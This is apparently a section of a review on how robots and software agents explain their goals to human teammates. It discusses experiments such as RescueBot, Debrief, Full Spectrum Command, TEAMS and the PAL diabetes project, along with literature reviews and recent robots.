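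Gong and Zhang (2018) made this timing part of the idea of explanation by treating an explanation as a signal of intention. Wallkötter and colleagues single out Gong and Zhang's interest in signalling what a robot intends before it acts. The robot then has to decide when to speak as well as what to say. The best moment for the warehouse robot is probably just before it turns round, because the worker would misread the turn.

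With a visual display, a robot does not have to choose when to explain itself. *Projecting Robot Intentions Through Visual Cues* (2023) compared two displays for people working beside a robot. One highlighted the object the robot was going for, and the other projected a moving image of the robot to preview its next motion. The highlight shows little more than the goal. The preview shows how the robot will get there, which matters more to someone whose hand is in its path.

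But a display doesn't fully meet the duty to inform a partner, since the agent can't tell whether anyone has read it. Klein and colleagues saw this problem at an army exercise, where a brigade commander called one of his staff because he couldn't tell whether that person had noticed a critical event on a large shared display. For a dropped delivery, the robot should probably announce the change and wait for an acknowledgement. A routine change of route could go on the screen.

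### Interruptions

Every announcement takes some of the listener's attention, and Klein and colleagues say every team member has a duty to limit such demands. They consider fixed alarm thresholds a poor way to do this because the alarms tend to go off too early or too late.

Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues (2017), in *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming*, propose that a robot should model its partner's workload and share only what is necessary. In their imagined rescue mission, a robot borrows equipment from another team with the consent of that team's human, but doesn't tell its own human partner, who is busy. This seems right, and it is compatible with the joint persistent goal, because the robot hasn't abandoned anything the two were doing together. The rule would be dangerous if the robot also kept quiet about giving up their search, because a busy partner is the least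 likely to notice.

RescueBot's messages did not measurably raise workload, which is somewhat reassuring, but they were short and the person had only one teammate. In Li and colleagues' experiment, communicating beliefs as well as goals made the team less efficient than communicating goals alone. Neither experiment tested how a worker handles messages from twenty robots, which is a different problem from sharing a map with one.

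### Relying on a teammate that makes mistakes

Verhagen concludes that explanations increased reliance on RescueBot, but the evidence is mixed. People relied significantly more on both robots that gave reasons than on the silent one, but only the adaptive robot also differed significantly from the transparent one. Of the six possible comparisons, only the one between the adaptive and silent robots would probably remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

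It is also unclear whether the extra reliance was a good thing. RescueBot had limitations but didn't misidentify victims, so leaving a victim to it was never a serious mistake. However, it moved more slowly than the person. Leaving victims to it would save time only if the person used that time well, and the performance results don't show that they did.

Another of Verhagen's experiments included an agent that made an error. Eighty people carried out a simulated rescue in one of four kinds of team. In two kinds, the person and the agent each acted alone, either because both could do every task or because each had its own tasks. In the third they could act jointly, and in the fourth they had to. Trust fell after the error and did not return to its earlier level in the teams with joint actions. But people's trust in those teams also matched the agent's actual trustworthiness most closely. The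 experiment varied how the teams worked, not what the agent explained, but it suggests that people may learn more about a robot's reliability by lifting a heavy object with it than by reading its messages.

The agent's degree of autonomy also matters. Verhagen studied agents that divided morally sensitive decisions between themselves and a human partner. People preferred being more involved to giving the agent more autonomy, and they took on greater moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences of a decision. That can be an advantage if the person really has control, but if the agent has in effect already decided, the explanation may leave the person feeling responsible for a choice they had little chance to change.

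Firefighters often steer robots by camera, which is difficult in smoke. Verhagen's firefighting system, TEAMS, instead proposes where the robot should go next, explains why, and drives it there. Verhagen tested TEAMS with people in person and showed videos of it to non-experts and to experts in the field. He concludes that it still needs better software, further refinement and training for its users. Since TEAMS changes who steers as well as what the robot explains, a comparison with remote control can't show how much the explanations contribute. Their timing is sensible, though, because a firefighter who hears the reason for a destination while the robot is on its way can send it somewhere else.

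## Evidence from deployed systems and literature reviews

In most of the experiments described so far, people dealt with an agent only briefly. A worker who shares a warehouse with a robot would hear its explanations for months, many of them about the same few decisions. The evidence on longer use comes mainly from military training simulators and a health project for children with diabetes.

### Training simulators

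After a live military exercise, soldiers hold an after-action review, where they can ask opponents and subordinates to explain their actions. If a computer controlled those opponents and subordinates, software has to provide the explanations.

Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, described Debrief, a program that answered questions about a simulated fighter pilot once its mission was over. To explain a decision, Debrief went through four steps:

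1. It recalled the situation in which the pilot made the decision.
2. It ran the pilot's decision-making program again in that situation, to check that the same decision came out.
3. It removed one fact at a time and ran the program again.
4. If the decision changed, it listed that fact as a reason, and could also report what the pilot would have done instead.

In one example, the pilot started using its weapons against an approaching aircraft. Debrief needed seven replays to find the relevant facts, which included that the aircraft was hostile and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. The user could then ask why the pilot believed the rules allowed it, and learn that a surveillance plane had confirmed the identification. These reasons are mostly beliefs about the situation, not goals. The method resembles the replay test for language models, except that Debrief used replays to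 find reasons rather than to check those the agent had already given.

Debrief could miss a reason that was the absence of something, unless the programmers had explicitly recorded that absence. A warehouse robot with this weakness might be unable to explain that it went to the charger because it had no record of a spare battery.

Debrief recorded the pilot's state when the pilot made a decision, and mainly had to reconstruct which parts of that state mattered. Harbers and colleagues are therefore slightly unfair when they describe it as working out what the pilot must have believed, without access to the pilot's actual beliefs.

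Ten years later, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) presented Full Spectrum Command, a game that trains US Army captains to command about 120 soldiers in urban combat. During the review, a trainee could click on any of these soldiers and choose from five questions about the platoon's mission, progress, division of work, casualties and ammunition. The answers could include a goal, such as clearing a building, and the steps towards it. But the game couldn't explain why a platoon has to secure the perimeter before it assaults the building, because its programmers had stored the order of the steps without the reason for it.

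Early versions also answered questions about smaller units. The developers removed these answers, partly to keep trainees' attention on the platoons and partly because the answers exposed behaviour that didn't match Army doctrine. Faithful explanations are awkward here because revealing a real fault in the simulated soldiers would have been useful to a developer but could have taught a trainee the wrong lesson.

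Instructors at Fort Benning taught infantry captains with test versions of this system from 2002 and the final version from February 2003, and US soldiers used it in Afghanistan to train captains in the new national army. In an Army evaluation in 2003, 60 percent of soldiers thought the game had high training value and 18 percent thought it had little or none. The evaluation wasn't designed to test the explanations, and its results did not cover them.

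In *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Core, Lane and colleagues (2006) aimed to build an explainer that could work with different simulators. One of their two versions let a student question a virtual doctor after failing to persuade him to move his clinic out of a danger zone. The doctor could explain that the negotiation failed because he no longer trusted the student, and that he felt less solidarity because the student had committed to an attack he opposed.

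Answers like these are possible only if the simulator represents motives. Core and colleagues give the example of soldiers who throw a grenade into a room before entering it. If the program lists the throw only as the step before entering, no explainer can recover the reason. A developer could write the missing reasons by hand in a separate file, but would have to update the file whenever the soldiers' behaviour changed. The doctor was still a prototype that worked with one sample conversation, and Core and colleagues had not yet evaluated it.

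Johnson had already tried Debrief with US Naval Reserve fighter pilots by 2010, when Harbers and colleagues knew of no empirical evaluation of the explanations from any of these systems. Johnson reported that Debrief's explanations were extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's performance and building confidence in it. The pilots often wanted to question the reasons Debrief gave, so Johnson added explanations of beliefs. But Johnson gives no figures and describes no comparison with pilots who received no explanations, so the trial is better evidence of what expert users ask for than of what explanations achieve.

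### The PAL project

The Personal Assistant for a healthy Lifestyle (PAL) project put an agent into the homes of children with type 1 diabetes for months, to teach them to manage the condition before puberty, when blood sugar control often gets worse. *Socio-Cognitive Engineering of a Robotic Partner for Child's Diabetes Self-Management* (Neerincx, van Vught and colleagues, 2019) describes how children met a Nao robot in hospitals and at diabetes camps, and used an on-screen version of it on a tablet at home. Each child chose learning goals with a health professional, such as recognising low blood sugar. The system offered quizzes, games and tips suited to those goals, and rewarded progress with coins that children could spend on new colours and dance moves for the avatar.

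Neerincx and colleagues report that the robot supported the children's autonomy, competence and sense of connection. That result is for the whole system, of which explanation was only one part.

Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application*, tested the explanations separately. Children aged 6 to 14 used the system for two and a half to three months. According to Kaptein's thesis, 48 children took part, 25 Dutch and 23 Italian, and the researchers excluded one because of a system error. The other 47 logged in 19 times on average (range 1 to 55).

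Each child alternated between three conditions:

- **None:** the agent made its suggestion without a reason.
- **Cognitive:** it added a goal, in the form "I want you to learn..."
- **Affective:** it added a goal in emotional terms, in the form "It would make me happy if you learn..."

A cognitive explanation can cite beliefs as well as goals, but here the explanations cited only goals. Both kinds were therefore goal-based and differed only in wording.

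The explanations were most prominent in a menu of four tasks that appeared whenever a child opened the application. The agent always recommended the first task, and in the cognitive and affective conditions it always gave a reason. It could also explain its quiz questions and tips, but generally did so unprompted only 20 percent of the time. Otherwise, the child had to press a question mark. The researchers looked at four outcomes, and their reported statistics imply the numbers of children in the middle column:

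| Outcome | Children in the test | Difference between conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of suggested tasks followed | 15 | Significant (p = 0.037) |
| Questions answered before closing the quiz | 21 | Not significant (p = 0.291) |
| Further tips requested | 47 | Not significant (p = 0.182) |
| Explanations requested | 3 | Too few to test |

Children followed 23 percent of the suggestions that came without an explanation, 7 percent of those with a cognitive explanation and 11 percent of those with an affective one. The effect was large for these 15 children, with condition accounting for about 40 percent of the variation in the test (Wilks' lambda = 0.60). But no difference between any two conditions remained significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

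Kaptein then combined the two kinds of explanation. Children followed 9 percent of explained suggestions, compared with 23 percent of unexplained ones (p = 0.011). These figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 24 percentage points for the difference. Kaptein added this test after the planned ones left the direction of the effect unclear, so it deserves somewhat less weight than its p-value suggests.

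### Why explained suggestions may have put children off

Kaptein offers three possible causes. The first is that children didn't read the longer messages and so chose more randomly from the menu. This doesn't fit the numbers very well, because a child who picked one of the four tasks at random would choose the recommended one 25 percent of the time. That is close to the rate without explanations and well above the 9 percent with them. Skipping the text could explain the result only if longer messages also made children close the menu more often.

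The second possibility is that children read the explanation and decided they already knew what the task would teach. A child who can recognise low blood sugar has good reason to skip a quiz about it. In that case the explanation worked, because it helped the child choose something more useful, even though the choice counted in the experiment as not following the suggestion. The third possibility is that some children became stubborn when told why they should practise.

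How the system chose its reasons may also have contributed. A single video could serve many unrelated learning goals, and the program mentioned one at random to keep the message short. A child might be told that a video would help her talk to friends about diabetes when its main use to her was something else. The explanation would be true of the video but might not mention the goal that had led the system to suggest it.

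The experiment can't separate these causes, because nobody asked the children why they chose a task. Kaptein recommends that future studies sometimes do so. The design had other limits as well:

- The wider project required all children to see the same content, so no group went without explanations throughout. Explanations in one session could have affected choices in the next.
- The agent suggested tasks only in the second phase of the study. This is probably part of the reason why the main result rests on 15 children.
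- Many children used the system actively for only a week or two. The researchers responded by switching conditions at every log-in instead of every week, which gave each child more variety but less time with any one kind of explanation.
- Explained suggestions were longer than unexplained ones. Without a comparison message of equal length, the effect of the goal can't be separated from the effect of extra reading.

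The children's choices and Winikoff's finding that explanations brought no significant gain in trust do not show that a warehouse robot should withhold explanations. A child can ignore a suggested quiz without consequence, but the worker at station 4 has to plan around a late delivery whether or not she likes the message. The possibility that the children already knew the reason is more relevant to her, because by her third month she will know why the robot recharges and may need to be told only about the delay.

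### How many systems reach users

Literature reviews give some idea of how unusual the PAL experiment was. Anjomshoae and colleagues started with 303 papers and kept 62, published up to 2018, that presented agents or robots able to communicate explanations. Of these, 59 percent (about 37 papers) included user studies, 9 percent had only computational evaluations, and 32 percent had no evaluation. Most of the user studies involved fairly simple scenarios.

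Robots working with people (29 percent), robot navigation (20 percent) and games (17 percent) made up two thirds of the applications. Search and rescue accounted for 10 percent, training for 9 percent and health for only 5 percent (about three papers). The review's example of a health application is an assistant for children with diabetes. These percentages are shares of all the papers, including those that did not test explanations on people.

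Sado and colleagues reviewed work from 2016 to 2020. The work from 2016 concentrated on human-robot collaboration, navigation and healthcare, and research spread to other areas over the next few years. To be included, a paper had to introduce a new method with explanations for users, but it did not have to report deploying the method. The review therefore shows which areas researchers were designing explanations for, which may be quite different from the areas where people were using them.

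Anjomshoae and colleagues did not count how long the user studies lasted. Neerincx and colleagues give some examples from research on long-term interaction with robots in general, whether or not the robots explained their goals:

| Robot | Contact with users |
|---|---|
| Adaptive robot for children in hospital | Three one-hour sessions, about two weeks apart |
| Tutor in a primary school | Four weekly sessions |
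| Language-learning companion in preschools | Three to seven sessions over two months |
| Robot for autistic children at home | 30 days |
| PAL | Up to six months |

A long study can involve little contact between participants and the system. A child in the preschool study might have met the robot only three times in two months, and some children in PAL hardly logged in.

Laboratory experiments are still more common than field deployments. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?*, a 2026 review, lists 58 papers with laboratory experiments and 17 with field deployments, including a few with both. The review covers robots that use language models for any purpose, so the number of deployed robots that explain their goals is presumably smaller.

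### Recent robots that explain themselves

Newer projects are closer to everyday use, but not quite there. *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People* (2025) tested a robot that spoke while it led people through a building, announcing, for example, that they were leaving the room, that the floor was wet, or which room they were passing. Participants compared the robot, with and without this commentary, to the mobility aid they already used. The messages were mostly about the surroundings and the next movement, which someone following the robot would reasonably want to know, but they provide little evidence of how people would respond to a robot that explained a change of goal.

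*Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) addresses repetition in explanations, a problem that emerges only with long use. Its kitchen robot hands objects to the user, points to them or puts them in boxes. A language model shortens the robot's explanations according to what the user probably already knows. If the robot explained a related point more than several weeks ago, the new explanation can mention that occasion.

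In the first week, a warehouse robot with this ability could give the worker its full reason for recharging, and later it could just say, "Recharging, 25 minutes." It would have to judge correctly what she remembered, and a new colleague at the same station would still need the full explanation. The kitchen robot's evaluation used synthetic data, which can test whether the software adapts its messages but not whether people find the shorter ones less bothersome.
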